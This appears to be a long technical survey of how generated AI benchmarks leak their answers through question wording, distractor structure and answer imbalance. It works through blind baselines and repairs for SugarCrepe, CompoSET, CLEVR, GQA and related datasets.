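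Judges that Xu and Gao had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7% on the original logs. On the changed logs, accuracy fell by 98 and 99 points for two versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and by 31 and 36 points for two versions of a model with 8 billion. The added text explains little of this, because it lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning. Yet at most 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to the final step, and most of the wrong answers named other steps after the error. A tester who counted only the answers that followed the cue would have missed the judges' dependence on it, so the change in accuracy matters too. The experiment covers one agent and one way of injecting errors, but the contrast is far too large to be noise.

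The designer of a generated test can run such experiments cheaply. In the red-cube example, the wording rule is right on 83.8% of the questions and wrong on the other 16.2%. Suppose a model uses the rule on a fraction *u* of the questions and looks at the picture for the rest, with accuracy *a*. Its expected scores are:

- where the rule is right: *u* + (1 − *u*)*a*
- where the rule is wrong: (1 − *u*)*a*

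The difference between the two is *u*. The vision model that scored 91% overall might score 91% on both groups, in which case it never used the rule. It might also score 96% and 66%, which would mean that it used the rule on 30% of the questions. At the extreme, scores of 100% and 44% would also give 91% overall, and would mean that it used the rule on 56% of the questions. Neither the overall score nor the blind model's 84% can distinguish these cases.

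This calculation assumes that the two groups are equally hard to answer from the picture. To make that more plausible, the designer can create pairs of scenes that differ in the colour of one object, so that the same question, "Is there a red cube?", has a different correct answer in each. The designer can also lengthen the short question to "Is there a cube of any colour?", which changes the cue but not the answer.

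### Models that never trained on the benchmark

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had apparently not learned where the reasoning stops in the agent logs, so that cue did not inflate their scores. Artifacts matter for a general-purpose model if it can learn them or infer them from what it already knows.

Training on data from the same generator is the most direct way. Brown and colleagues' 10,000 training questions, described earlier, had this effect on a video model, and Xu and Gao's judges needed only about 250 logs each.

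Public copies of a benchmark can also end up in training data, and the patterns in them carry over to fresh items. How much exposure a model needs is unclear. Jia and Wu found some effect when about 1% of the fine-tuning questions carried the tag, but their tag was perfectly reliable. A few benchmark items scattered through web text would be a much weaker signal.

Elazar and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 had memorised MNLI. With nine solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 answered 77.4% of the ordinary items correctly but changed its answer on only 62.0% of the mismatched pairs. Without examples, it answered 53.7% correctly and changed its answer on 92.9% of the pairs. Memorisation alone doesn't easily explain this difference. The model may have picked up the cue from the examples.

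Other work supports this possibility. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models exploit shortcuts in prompt examples and that larger models were more likely to do so. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested an extreme case by showing six models eight examples, all labelled "cat", before asking them to classify short descriptions as "dog" or "cat". The models got at most 12% of the dogs right, compared with 51% to 86% after balanced examples. These were small models without chat training, and in one chat-trained model the usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points.

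Prompts nearly this lopsided can occur by accident. The correct answer to 53% of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2", so about one in twenty random draws of eight examples would include at least seven with that answer. When seven of the eight examples were labeled "cat", the largest model in Liu's study still got only 42% of the dogs right. Evaluators can avoid this by balancing the example answers within each question type, or by giving no examples.

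## Answer options that reveal the correct one

A multiple-choice generator usually makes wrong options by altering the correct one, because unrelated options are too easy to reject. But when every wrong option is an altered copy of the correct one, a solver may be able to identify the original without reading the question.

### Finding the answer by majority vote

Raven-style matrix puzzles, named after an intelligence test for people, show a 3-by-3 grid of panels with the last one missing. The figures change from panel to panel by a rule, and the solver picks the panel that completes the pattern. Suppose a generator draws one figure in each panel, varies its shape, size and colour, and offers eight options. In one puzzle the answer is a large black triangle. The generator makes each of the seven distractors by changing one attribute of the answer: the shape in three of them, the size in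 two and the colour in two.

| Option | Shape | Size | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | triangle | large | black |
| Shape changed | square | large | black |
| Shape changed | circle | large | black |
| Shape changed | star | large | black |
| Size changed | triangle | medium | black |
| Size changed | triangle | small | black |
| Colour changed | triangle | large | white |
| Colour changed | triangle | large | grey |

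In one puzzle, five of the eight answer options are triangles, six are large and six are black. A solver can find the correct answer, a large black triangle, by choosing the most common value of each attribute without looking at the grid. The same method solves all the other puzzles from this generator.

Spreading the changes differently among the attributes doesn't help much. If *k* distractors change an attribute, its correct value remains in 8 − *k* options and no other value can occur more than *k* times, so the vote is right whenever *k* is 3 or less. Hiding all three attributes would take at least four changes to each, or 12 in total. Seven distractors with one change each make only seven changes, enough to hide at most one attribute.

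The correct option resembles the others more than they resemble each other, which is also why the middle value of 39, 42 and 46 in the first section was easy to pick.

A partial-input baseline can find this pattern only if it is given all the options together. A classifier that scores each panel separately would perform near chance, because a large black triangle is the answer in some puzzles and a distractor in others.

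### Splitting the options in half

To repair the puzzle, the generator can pick one alternative to each of the answer's values, such as square for triangle, small for large and white for black, and offer all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each value then appears in four of the eight options, so every vote is a tie. Three distractors differ from the answer in one attribute, three differ in two, and one differs in all three, for a total of 12 changes.

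This set of eight options is symmetrical. Swapping "triangle" and "square" throughout leaves the same set, as does swapping the sizes or the colours. Because these swaps can turn any option into any other, no rule that only compares the options with each other can identify the correct one with better than one-in-eight accuracy.

A rule based on the values might still work. Suppose there are five sizes, each equally often correct, and the wrong option is always a neighbouring size. When the options are sizes 1 and 2, size 1 is correct twice as often, because size 1 has only one neighbour and size 2 has two. The generator can avoid this by choosing the pair of sizes first, tossing a coin to decide which is correct, and then building the grid.

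The repair also makes the test a little easier for a solver with partial skill. Someone who has worked out only the shape has four options left and will guess right 25% of the time. Someone who has worked out both the shape and the size will guess right 50% of the time. In the flawed set, the same solvers would have scored 20% and 33% if they didn't know about the vote.

### The same fault in current benchmarks

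Two benchmarks from 2026 have distractors that reveal the correct answer in this way. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) describes a program that combines objects and colours at random into captions such as "a red cube and a blue sphere", has an image generator draw them, and then makes wrong captions from the same words. Its Swap test exchanges the colours, so with two objects the right and wrong captions mirror each other, like the options of the repaired matrix.

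Their Confusion test instead offers every way of filling the four slots with those two objects and two colours, including repeats such as "a red cube and a red sphere". That makes 16 options, so guessing scores about 6%. But the correct caption always has two different objects and two different colours. Twelve of the 16 captions repeat an object or a colour, so a solver who rules those out and guesses among the other four will score 25% without the image.

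Sbrolli and colleagues checked their captions by having a language model, Gemma 3 12B, choose between them without seeing the image. It scored 51.2% on two-object swaps, where chance is 50%, and 6.5% on the Confusion test. They concluded that the benchmark is free of linguistic artifacts, but the arithmetic rules this out for the Confusion test, where the correct caption never repeats a word. The model had not been trained on any of the items and evidently did not use this pattern.

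CompHall is a set of three-option questions that a program writes from image annotations. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026), each question has a "near" distractor and a "far" one. For a question about a man and his pants, the options are that the man is wearing the pants, that the pants are wearing the man, and that the man is wearing the Wii remote. Two of the options have the man as their subject and two mention the pants, but only the correct one does both. Every question of this type has the same structure, so a solver could get all of them right by counting words.

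CompHall's counting questions offer the true number and two wrong numbers, one off by 1 and the other off by 2, for example 11, 10 and 13. If the program chooses at random whether each wrong number is too high or too low, half of the questions have unevenly spaced options, and the answer is the middle one. In the other half the options are consecutive, and the answer is the lowest or the highest. A solver who knows this can score 75%, compared with 33% by chance. The six models that Chodavarapu tested with a plain grey image scored between 22% and 34% on these questions, so they missed the pattern, as GPT-5.4 did on VSI-Bench. It is safer to write down how the program makes each distractor and work out what a solver could infer than to rely on such tests.

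### Wrong captions that nobody would write

The statement that the pants are wearing the man is also a weak distractor because it's absurd. With only two options there is no majority to count, but a solver can still reject one that makes no sense.

The answer options revealed the correct one in a group of benchmarks meant to test whether models understand how the words of a caption combine. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of them, ARO, which has more than 50,000 items. A program generated a correct caption and a swapped one for each annotated photograph. In 23,937 items it swaps the two sides of a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In 28,748 others it swaps attributes, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door".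 Two further tasks take captions written by people and shuffle the words in four ways, which gives five options and a chance level of 20%.

One of the models they tested was CLIP, which converts images and captions into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. It got 62% on the attributes, where chance is 50%. They concluded that models of this kind treat a caption as a "bag of words" and largely ignore word order.

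*CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2022) generated wrong captions by replacing a word, swapping two words or adding a negation. It used a dictionary of word relations to avoid replacements that might also be true of the picture, and a language model to choose the most sensible replacements. Some odd captions still got through, including "Olives and grape inside a plate".

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed how much the captions alone can reveal the correct answer. It used two text-only models, Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and another that scores grammar. For each item, it chose the caption with the higher score, then compared the results with those of 17 versions of CLIP that did see the image.

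| Task | Better of the two text-only models | Best of 17 CLIP models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARO, swapped relations | 61.7% | 53.9% |
| ARO, swapped attributes | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| ARO, shuffled captions (COCO) | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| CREPE, replaced words | 43.7% | 27.6% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| CREPE, negations | 66.2% | 31.3% |

The text-only models won on nine of the ten tasks Hsieh and colleagues tried, including three from another benchmark, VL-CheckList. General language models do even better on some of these tasks. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, matched or beat vision-language models of about the same size on ARO. In *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026), a larger version of GPT-2 picked the unshuffled caption 97% to 98% of the time.

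If anything, these results strengthen what Yuksekgonul and colleagues said about CLIP, because CLIP failed to reject captions that a grammar checker rejects. High scores mean less, because a model could get them through this shortcut. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) used captioning models to estimate how probable each option was as a caption for the image. This gave nearly perfect accuracy on ARO, but much of it could have come from the captions alone.

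### The repair in SugarCrepe

Hsieh and colleagues then built a replacement, SugarCrepe, with 7,512 items based on COCO images and captions. In the first of three stages, they asked ChatGPT to alter the correct caption by replacing, swapping or adding something, while keeping it sensible and grammatical. For example, where a rule had turned a woman behind a fence into a fence behind a woman, ChatGPT instead put an elephant behind the fence, looking at the woman. The team left out shuffled captions, which are almost never fluent, and negations, because the word "no" or "not" is enough to identify the wrong caption. In the second stage, people looked at the images and removed altered captions that happened to be true.

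The third stage is a filter, which they call adversarial refinement. Every item gets two numbers:

- *g*₁ = Vera's score for the correct caption minus its score for the wrong one
- *g*₂ = the same difference for the grammar model

Each number lies between −1 and 1, so every item is a point in a square. Hsieh and colleagues divided the square into 100 × 100 cells, paired each cell with the one opposite it through the centre, and kept equal numbers of items from the two cells of each pair. For example, if the correct caption is ahead by about 0.3 in plausibility and 0.1 in grammar in 40 items, and the wrong caption is ahead by the same amounts in 10, the filter keeps 10 of each and discards the other 30. When a solver sees one caption ahead by those amounts, that caption is now correct half of the time. The same is true for every other pair of gaps, so no rule based on these two scores can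 do better than 50%, except by using small differences within a cell.

The two text-only models scored between 49% and 50% on all seven kinds of item. Because the filter used the same two models, this result confirms only that the filter worked, and Hsieh and colleagues say that other cues may remain.

The results for NegCLIP, a popular training method that fine-tunes CLIP to tell correct captions from generated wrong ones, are more informative. To make the comparison fair, Hsieh and colleagues also used rules to generate wrong captions for COCO images. In the table, the first score in each pair is for CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, and the second is for NegCLIP.

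| Wrong captions used in training | Test on rule-made captions of the same kind | Test on SugarCrepe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced words | 77.1% → 94.5% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| Swapped words | 68.8% → 94.5% | 70.8% → 76.2% |
| Negations | 61.2% → 99.5% | 85.6% → 85.8% (added words) |

On the rule-made captions, NegCLIP came close to the human accuracy of 95.3% for replaced words. On SugarCrepe, most of the gain disappeared. Hsieh and colleagues attribute the difference to artifacts that the model had learned from the rules. The first two rows support this explanation well, but the third is weaker evidence because recognising a negation and noticing an added object are different tasks.

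### What the filter missed

Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks of this type in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* and found that SugarCrepe, too, could often be answered without the images. They trained a small captioning model and gave it only the two captions of each item. It averaged 82.4% over the seven kinds of item, while CLIP, which was also given the images, averaged 72.9%.

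They also repeated the test with the grammar model from the filter and some related models. The grammar model averaged 52.7%. Two models from the same family, trained on other tasks, reached 67.8% and 68.5%, and Flan-T5-XL, a larger language model, reached 79.5%. The filter had removed little beyond what its own models could detect.

A good part of the leak comes from caption length. In 2,754 of the 7,512 items, ChatGPT made the wrong caption by adding something to the correct one, so the wrong caption is nearly always longer. A solver who picks the shorter caption in those items and guesses in the rest would average about 64% accuracy across the seven kinds of item.

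Length also makes blind scores for SugarCrepe hard to compare. A language model computes the probability of a caption by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every factor is below one, so a longer caption tends to get a lower total. Many testers therefore average over the tokens, but this can favor longer captions, since an extra phrase may be easy to predict from the words around it. Udandarao and colleagues tried both methods with LLaMA-13B. On items with an added object, it scored 92.0% with the total and 16.3% with the average. Even the low score is evidence of a shortcut, because choosing the caption with the lower average would have scored 83.7%.

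This probably explains a recent result that seems to show SugarCrepe is free of this shortcut. *Whispers from the Neighbors* reports that GPT-2 scored 44.4% on SugarCrepe without the images, which is below chance, and treats SugarCrepe as the exception among the benchmarks it tested. That figure is an average over all items, so kinds with more items count for more. Weighted the same way, LLaMA's per-token scores average 44.9%, but its score would be 71.3% using total probability. GPT-2's low score is therefore weak evidence that the captions don't reveal the correct answer.

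Style is another cue, because people wrote the correct captions and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. When Udandarao and colleagues trained their captioning model further on COCO, its blind score on replaced objects rose from 58.5% to 71.6%. It may have learned how COCO captions sound, or which objects tend to occur together in COCO photographs. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that many methods train on COCO and may therefore gain an advantage on SugarCrepe. Consistent with this, Hsieh and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, without any wrong captions, raised CLIP's score on added words from 75.1% to 85.6%. Some of that gain could come from better vision, but the benchmark can't show how much.

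*Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) describes a captioning model that saw the images and was almost perfect on the items with added words. It failed only where the writer of the correct caption had made a typo, such as "toliet", so even its errors reflect how the captions were written. Because the blind model of Udandarao and colleagues scored 98% to 99% on the same kinds of item, a nearly perfect score on them is no evidence that a model used the image.

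The other kinds of item are less flawed. On replaced objects, CLIP scored 90.9% and the best blind model 71.6%, so the image clearly helps. On replaced attributes, they scored 80.0% and 74.8%. Someone who has to use SugarCrepe can leave out the items with added words and report each remaining kind separately, next to a blind score.

### Making each caption correct once

Udandarao and colleagues recommend against relying on a filter because another model will probably find a cue that the filter's model missed. They suggest taking correct and wrong captions from the same source and scoring several images and captions together.

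Each of the 1,776 items in *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) has two images that differ in one detail, such as the colour of a tin, and two captions that differ in the same detail. One AI model wrote all the captions. The tested model scores how well the image and caption match in each of the four possible pairs, and passes only if both correct pairs score higher than both incorrect ones. Four random scores can fall in 24 orders, and the two correct pairs come first in 4 of these, so a model that scores at random passes 1/6 of the time (16.7%).

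Each caption is now correct for one image and wrong for the other. A model that picks a caption because it sounds more natural will pick the same one for both images and fail. A text-only solver therefore scores zero, well below chance. A model that picks the same image for both captions also fails.

Delisle and Perona tested 22 CLIP-type models. The best scored 13.9%, compared with 84.3% on SugarCrepe. On items that swap the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 models scored 5.8% or less. Delisle and Perona take this as a sign that the models systematically rate the wrong pairing higher. But a model that rates one of the captions higher whatever the image would also score close to zero.

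They conclude that recent progress on such benchmarks is largely an artifact of the benchmarks' design. Their own figures suggest that this goes too far. *BiVLC* (2024) extends SugarCrepe with generated images that match the wrong captions, so it also has two images and two captions per item. The model that got 13.9% on CompoSET got 49.5% on BiVLC, three times the chance level. A preference for natural-sounding captions can't produce that score. BiVLC might contain a subtler cue, if models can match captions in ChatGPT's style with images that look generated, but the gap is more likely because CompoSET is harder. The two images in each CompoSET item differ in about 8% of their pixels, compared with about 97% in BiVLC.

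The order of the options matters too. When Delisle and Perona asked chat models to choose between two images, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 76.5% of the time if the correct image came first and 30.0% if it came second. They asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. On a sample of 200 items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 12.0%. Anthropic and Google have both released stronger models since.

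Where a second image isn't available, a tester can correct the model's scores instead. Lin and colleagues start from the observation that a captioning model's score mixes two things: how well a caption fits the image and how common such captions are. They divide by the second:

score = P(caption | image) / P(caption)^α

They estimate P(caption) by giving the model images of random noise. The score is unchanged with α = 0 and fully corrected with α = 1. In one of their examples, the true caption is "people are posing in a kitchen" and the wrong one is the more common "people are cooking in a kitchen". Suppose the model gives the true and wrong captions probabilities of 0.002 and 0.003 with the image, and 0.001 and 0.004 without it. The wrong caption then has the higher uncorrected score. With α = 1, each caption's first probability is divided by its second, which gives the true caption a score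 of 2 and the wrong one 0.75.

The correction needs a model that outputs probabilities, and it doesn't change the benchmark, so other models can still use the cue. But if accuracy is highest with α near zero, as Lin and colleagues expect for shuffled captions, that is a warning that the benchmark probably rewards choosing plausible text.

### Why the flaw keeps coming back

SugarCrepe's three-stage repair takes a lot of work because people have to check the captions. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that text-only models can exploit rule-made captions, but says the repair is not feasible at the scale of its own benchmark. Its benchmark instead replaces one element of the caption with another of the same type.

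CompHall, from November 2026, went back to swapping subject and object by rule. Its automatic filter removes very short questions, duplicate options and giveaway words such as "obviously", but nobody checked the items by hand. Chodavarapu reports that on 500 additional questions like the one about the pants, six models scored 66% to 95% when given a grey image instead of the real one, where chance is 33%. With one of the two prompts, all six did better without the real image. After fine-tuning on CompHall's training questions with a faulty version of the training method, one model scored 98.4% with the image and 99.2% without it.

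The Swap test of Sbrolli and colleagues suggests an easier way to make wrong captions. Their program draws the objects and colours at random, so before any filtering both captions in a pair are equally likely to be the correct one, and neither sounds more human than the other. The filtering could introduce a shortcut, because only 26% to 36% of the two-object colour captions passed the automatic checks on the generated images. If the image generator fails more often on unusual combinations, such as a magenta banana, the captions kept as correct will be the more ordinary ones. The blind score of 51.2% suggests that any such effect is small, but a trained probe would be a stricter check.

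## Balancing the answers to generated visual questions: CLEVR and GQA

A question such as "What colour is the apple?" has no answer options to compare, so a solver without the picture has to rely on which answers are common and how the question is worded. CLEVR, which uses computer-drawn solids, and GQA, which uses photographs, both discard some of their generated questions to spread the answers more evenly and make them harder to guess. On both benchmarks, a model that cannot see the picture still scores higher than always giving the most frequent answer.

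### How CLEVR chooses its questions

CLEVR has about a million questions on 100,000 pictures. Johnson and colleagues organised its generator into 90 *question families*. Each family has one program with slots and an average of four sentence templates that express it in different words. "How many red things are there?" and "How many metal things are there?" belong to the same family because they fill different slots of the same program.

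Most ways of filling the slots produce a question that the generator must reject because it is ambiguous (*ill-posed*) or mentions an unnecessary object (*degenerate*). Some families have up to 19 slots, so trying combinations at random would take far too long. Instead, the generator fills the slots one at a time and drops a partial question as soon as the scene rules it out. For example, it never finishes a question about something to the right of the sphere if the scene has no sphere.

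In the last step, *rejection sampling*, the generator computes the answer to each candidate question and discards the question if that answer is already too common in its family. Johnson and colleagues balanced answers within families because questions from one family share most of their wording, so a model could easily exploit a family in which some answers were much more common than others.

A script that CLEVR's first author posted on GitHub under the name jcjohnson shows how answers can be balanced, although it may not be the exact version used to generate the released questions. It counts the answers in each question family and rejects a question if the count for its answer is more than 1.1 times the family's second-highest count or more than five times the median count. In a yes-or-no family, the second-highest count is that of the rarer answer, so "yes" and "no" stay within about 10%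 of each other.

The same rule is much weaker for counting questions, which have 11 possible answers. It limits only the most common answer, so the answers 1 and 2 can rise together and make up most of the tally. The median rule should prevent this, but it rejects nothing until an answer has more than 25 questions, because the script treats any median below 5 as 5. By default, the script writes ten questions per picture and resets the tallies every 250 pictures. That averages about 28 questions per reset for each of the 90 question families, so the median rule would rarely apply.

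### What the wording of CLEVR questions still reveals

Johnson and colleagues tested the result by giving only the questions to an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence word by word. It scored about 60% on existence questions, where always giving the most frequent answer would score 50%, and 42% on counting questions, where the same strategy would score 35%. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) repeated these tests and published more exact figures in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*. The last column of the table shows the scores of a simple model that combines the LSTM with features of the picture.

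| Type of question | Most frequent answer | Question only | Question and picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a …? | 50.2% | 61.8% | 68.2% |
| How many …? | 34.6% | 42.5% | 47.8% |
| Are there equally many …? | 51.4% | 63.0% | 60.8% |
| Are there fewer …? | 51.6% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| Are there more …? | 50.5% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| What colour is …? | 13.4% | 12.2% | 22.4% |
| All questions | 42.1% | 47.0% | 54.3% |

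Balancing worked for questions about colour, size, material and shape. On colour questions, the blind model did no better than guessing among eight colours. Cues remain in questions about whether objects exist and how many there are.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that a longer description makes "no" a more likely answer to an existence question, as in the red-cube example. Balancing by family doesn't remove this cue because a single family contains both short and long descriptions.

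The posted script would add to this cue. For a simple question such as "Are there any red cubes?", it lists every description that fits something in the scene, then adds an equal number of made-up descriptions to supply enough "no" answers. It makes up each one by picking random values for size, colour, material and shape, with "unspecified" as one possible value for each. Colour has eight real values, so a made-up description leaves the colour out only one time in nine.

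As a result, the made-up descriptions, which fit nothing in the scene, are longer. In a scene with six objects, they specify about 3.1 of the four attributes on average, compared with about 2.3 for descriptions that fit something. Answering "yes" when the question specifies at most two attributes and "no" otherwise would be right about 70% of the time, even when the two answers are equally common. Among existence questions, the script makes up descriptions only for those without a spatial relation, which may be one reason the blind model scored less than 70% on existence questions overall.

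Counting is harder to balance because a scene has only three to ten objects and most questions ask about only some of them. High counts are therefore rare whatever the sampler does, and Johnson and colleagues pushed the answers towards a uniform distribution without enforcing it. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) built a follow-up test, *CLOSURE*, with CLEVR's generator and found that answers of 4 or more are very unlikely. They also found that, because of a quirk in the code, the answer is never 0 if a question joins two descriptions with "or" and includes a complex spatial relation. For their own counting questions, they allowed only the answers 1, 2 and 3 and rejected more candidates until the three were equally common. A blind guess is then right a third of the time, but the test no longer covers larger numbers.

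The strongest cues are in questions that compare two counts, such as "Are there fewer small blue metal cubes than spheres?", because the longer description usually fits fewer objects. Results from one model in the original study support this explanation. The model received the picture but only an average of the question's word vectors, which doesn't show which words belong to which description, and it did no better than chance on these questions.

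The comparison questions also show why a blind score should appear next to every other score. On "fewer" questions, a model that saw the picture got 74.3% and the blind model got 73.2%, so the first score alone is little evidence that the model could count. On "equally many" questions, the model that saw the picture did worse than the blind model.

Bahdanau and colleagues list several later models that reached 97% to 99% on CLEVR. A blind model can't get close to that, because it has to guess among eight answers on colour questions. The later models clearly used the pictures, though not necessarily in the way the questions were meant to require.

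### Shortcuts that use the picture

CLEVR's long questions are meant to need many steps of reasoning, but Johnson and colleagues found that accuracy on attribute questions barely changed with program length. This is because many long questions have a short equivalent. For example, the question "What colour is the cube behind the cylinder?" might be asked about a scene with two brown cubes and a grey cylinder. It is neither ill-posed nor degenerate, since "the cube" alone would fit two objects, but a solver can ignore the cylinder, look at either cube and still answer "brown".

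To measure this, Johnson and colleagues defined the *effective size* of a question. They remove steps from the start of its program and let the remaining steps work on the whole scene. The shortest program that still gives the same answer is the effective question, and its number of steps is the effective size. Here the full program has seven steps:

1. take all the objects
2. keep the cylinders
3. check that there is exactly one
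4. find everything behind it
5. keep the cubes
6. check that there is exactly one
7. report its colour

The program does not need steps 2 to 4. Without them, it takes all the objects, keeps the cubes and reports their colour. The check for a single object no longer applies, so the program finds two cubes, both brown. Removing the cube filter as well would give both brown and grey, so the effective size is four. When Johnson and colleagues sorted the questions by effective size, every model's accuracy fell as the size increased.

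A solver can score well above chance while ignoring part of the question, such as the word "behind". Suppose a scene has two cubes whose materials and colours are independent, and the solver reports on one of them at random. It picks the right cube half of the time. When it picks the wrong one, the material still matches half of the time and the colour one time in eight. It would therefore get 75% on material questions and 56% on colour questions.

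The second shortcut of this kind is absolute position. One CLEVR question asks about the material of a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. Only one purple cube is in the front half of the picture, so a solver can find it without looking for the sphere. Johnson and colleagues identified such questions by reinterpreting the spatial steps, so that "in front of the sphere" meant "in the front half of the picture", and checking whether the answer stayed the same.

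They then left those questions out and scored the models on the rest. Their best model, which uses attention to focus on parts of the picture, did noticeably worse on attribute questions. On counting questions that involve spatial relations, no model beat the blind LSTM, and on existence questions none beat always giving the most frequent answer. They concluded that the models had not learned what the spatial words mean.

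Balancing the answers can't remove either shortcut, and testing a blind model can't reveal them, because both depend on the picture. A designer with a generator can find them with little computation by running the shortened or altered program on the stored scene for every question. The designer can then report accuracy separately for the questions whose answer changes. CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing, exposes another shortcut that uses the picture.

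### From drawn scenes to photographs

CLEVR's attributes are random, so knowing that an object is a cube doesn't help predict its colour. In photographs, most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden. Hudson and Manning (2019) built the question generator in *GQA* for real photographs and had to deal with these regularities as well.

CLEVR and GQA both generate questions from *scene graphs*, which describe pictures as networks. Each object in a picture is a node with attributes such as "red" or "wooden", and a link between two nodes records a relation, such as an apple being on a table. CLEVR's scene graphs come from the program that created the scenes. GQA's come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that people had annotated by hand. Hudson and Manning merged synonyms, removed odd relations, and used object detectors to check that objects missing from the annotations were also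 absent from the pictures.

The GQA generator combines the scene graphs with 524 sentence patterns. Each question has a *functional program*, a list of the steps that lead to the answer. For "What colour is the apple on the white table?", the steps are to select the table, check that it is white, move to the apple on it, and report the apple's colour. The generator avoids questions that contain their own answer, such as "What colour is the red apple?"

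Questions with the answer "no" have to ask about something that isn't in the picture. Choosing it at random would produce absurd questions, like the absurd captions in the previous section, so the generator chooses decoys by how likely they are to occur in the same relation and alongside the other objects in the picture. For a girl eating cake, it might ask whether she is eating ice cream.

The generator produced 22.7 million questions. Hudson and Manning then used the programs to sort them into groups at two levels. The *global* group is the type of answer, such as colour. The *local* group adds the subject, such as apple colour or table material.

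Global and local balance both matter. If a benchmark has equally many questions about red tomatoes, yellow bananas and green grass, the colours are balanced globally, but a blind solver that knows which colour goes with which object would still get every question right. Balancing answers within local groups reduces this cue.

### Smoothing the answers step by step

Within each group, Hudson and Manning go through the answers from the most to the least frequent. At each step, the answers covered so far are the head and the remaining ones are the tail. If the head has more than *b* times as many questions as the tail, they discard questions from the head at random until the ratio is *b*.

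Suppose a group of apple questions has 600 with the answer "red", 250 with "green", 100 with "yellow" and 50 with "brown", and *b* is 3.

| | Red | Green | Yellow | Brown | Best blind guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 600 | 250 | 100 | 50 | 60% |
| After step 1 | 600 | 250 | 100 | 50 | 60% |
| After step 2 | 318 | 132 | 100 | 50 | 53% |
| After an unrestricted step 3 | 87 | 36 | 27 | 50 | 43% |

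In step 1, the head is red alone, with 600 questions against 400 in the tail. The ratio is 1.5, so nothing changes. In step 2, the head is red and green, with 850 questions against 150. The head is limited to 3 × 150 = 450 questions, so the red and green counts are each multiplied by 450/850, which leaves about 318 and 132. The best blind guess is still "red", but it is now right 53% of the time instead of 60%.

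Without another rule, step 3 would change which answers are more common than others. The head is now red, green and yellow, with 550 questions, and the tail is brown, with 50. Reducing the head to 150 questions would make brown apples more common than green or yellow ones. Hudson and Manning prevent this by setting a minimum and a maximum for the ratio of each answer's count to the count of the answer ranked just above it. A maximum of 1, for example, keeps each answer from becoming more common than the one above it.

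The ratio limits must sometimes override *b*. If brown has 50 questions and the ranking has to stay the same, the other three colours need at least 50 each, so the head is at least 150. Meeting a cap of 3 would then require keeping exactly 50 questions for each colour and discarding 80% of the group. With ten colours the cap would be impossible to meet, because even equal counts give a ratio of 9 at the last step.

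The minimum ratio makes the answers more even. If each answer must be at least half as common as the next more common answer, red can have no more than twice as many questions as green. Applied after step 2, this limit would cut red from 318 to 265 and lower the accuracy of the best blind guess to 48%.

### How much the smoothing achieved

The released benchmark has 1.7 million questions, about one in 13 of those generated. The smoothing accounts for only part of the reduction, since Hudson and Manning also adjusted the mix of question types and removed near-duplicates.

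They report that the smoothing raised the entropy of the answers by 72%. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable an answer is, in bits. Two equally common answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. The apple group's entropy rises by 14%, from 1.49 bits at the start to 1.70 bits after step 2, and would rise by 34% if all four colours were equally common. A rise of 72% is possible only if the original answers were very lopsided, with at most 58% of the maximum entropy. The increase doesn't show how well a blind model can still do, because the question may contain cues other than its group.

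Hudson and Manning tested this with several models. The strongest was MAC, a network they had designed for multi-step reasoning. The human figures come from majority votes among five people on each of 4,000 random questions.

| | All | Open | Binary | Comparison | Existence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most frequent answer in the local group | 31.3% | 17.0% | 47.5% | 41.9% | 54.0% |
| Blind LSTM | 41.1% | 22.7% | 61.9% | 57.8% | 74.3% |
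| LSTM with picture features | 46.6% | 31.8% | 63.3% | 56.6% | 75.9% |
| MAC | 54.1% | 38.9% | 71.2% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| Humans | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 88.1% |

The blind LSTM scores almost 10 points higher than guessing the most frequent answer in each local group, which means that much of what it learned consists of patterns finer than the groups Hudson and Manning balanced. It answers only 22.7% of open questions correctly, which they count as a success. On VQA 2.0, an earlier benchmark of human-written questions, blind models answered 27% of open questions and 67% of binary ones correctly. GQA is therefore somewhat harder to guess, although the two benchmarks' questions differ.

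Existence questions, such as "Is there an apple in the picture?", have a strong cue in their wording. The blind model got 74.3% of them right, only 7 points less than MAC. Always choosing the most frequent answer in the local group gets 54.0%, so the main object alone can't explain the blind model's score. Some of these questions name two objects, such as "Do you see either an apple or a banana there?" Part of the cue may lie in how the question combines them, but Hudson and Manning didn't test this.

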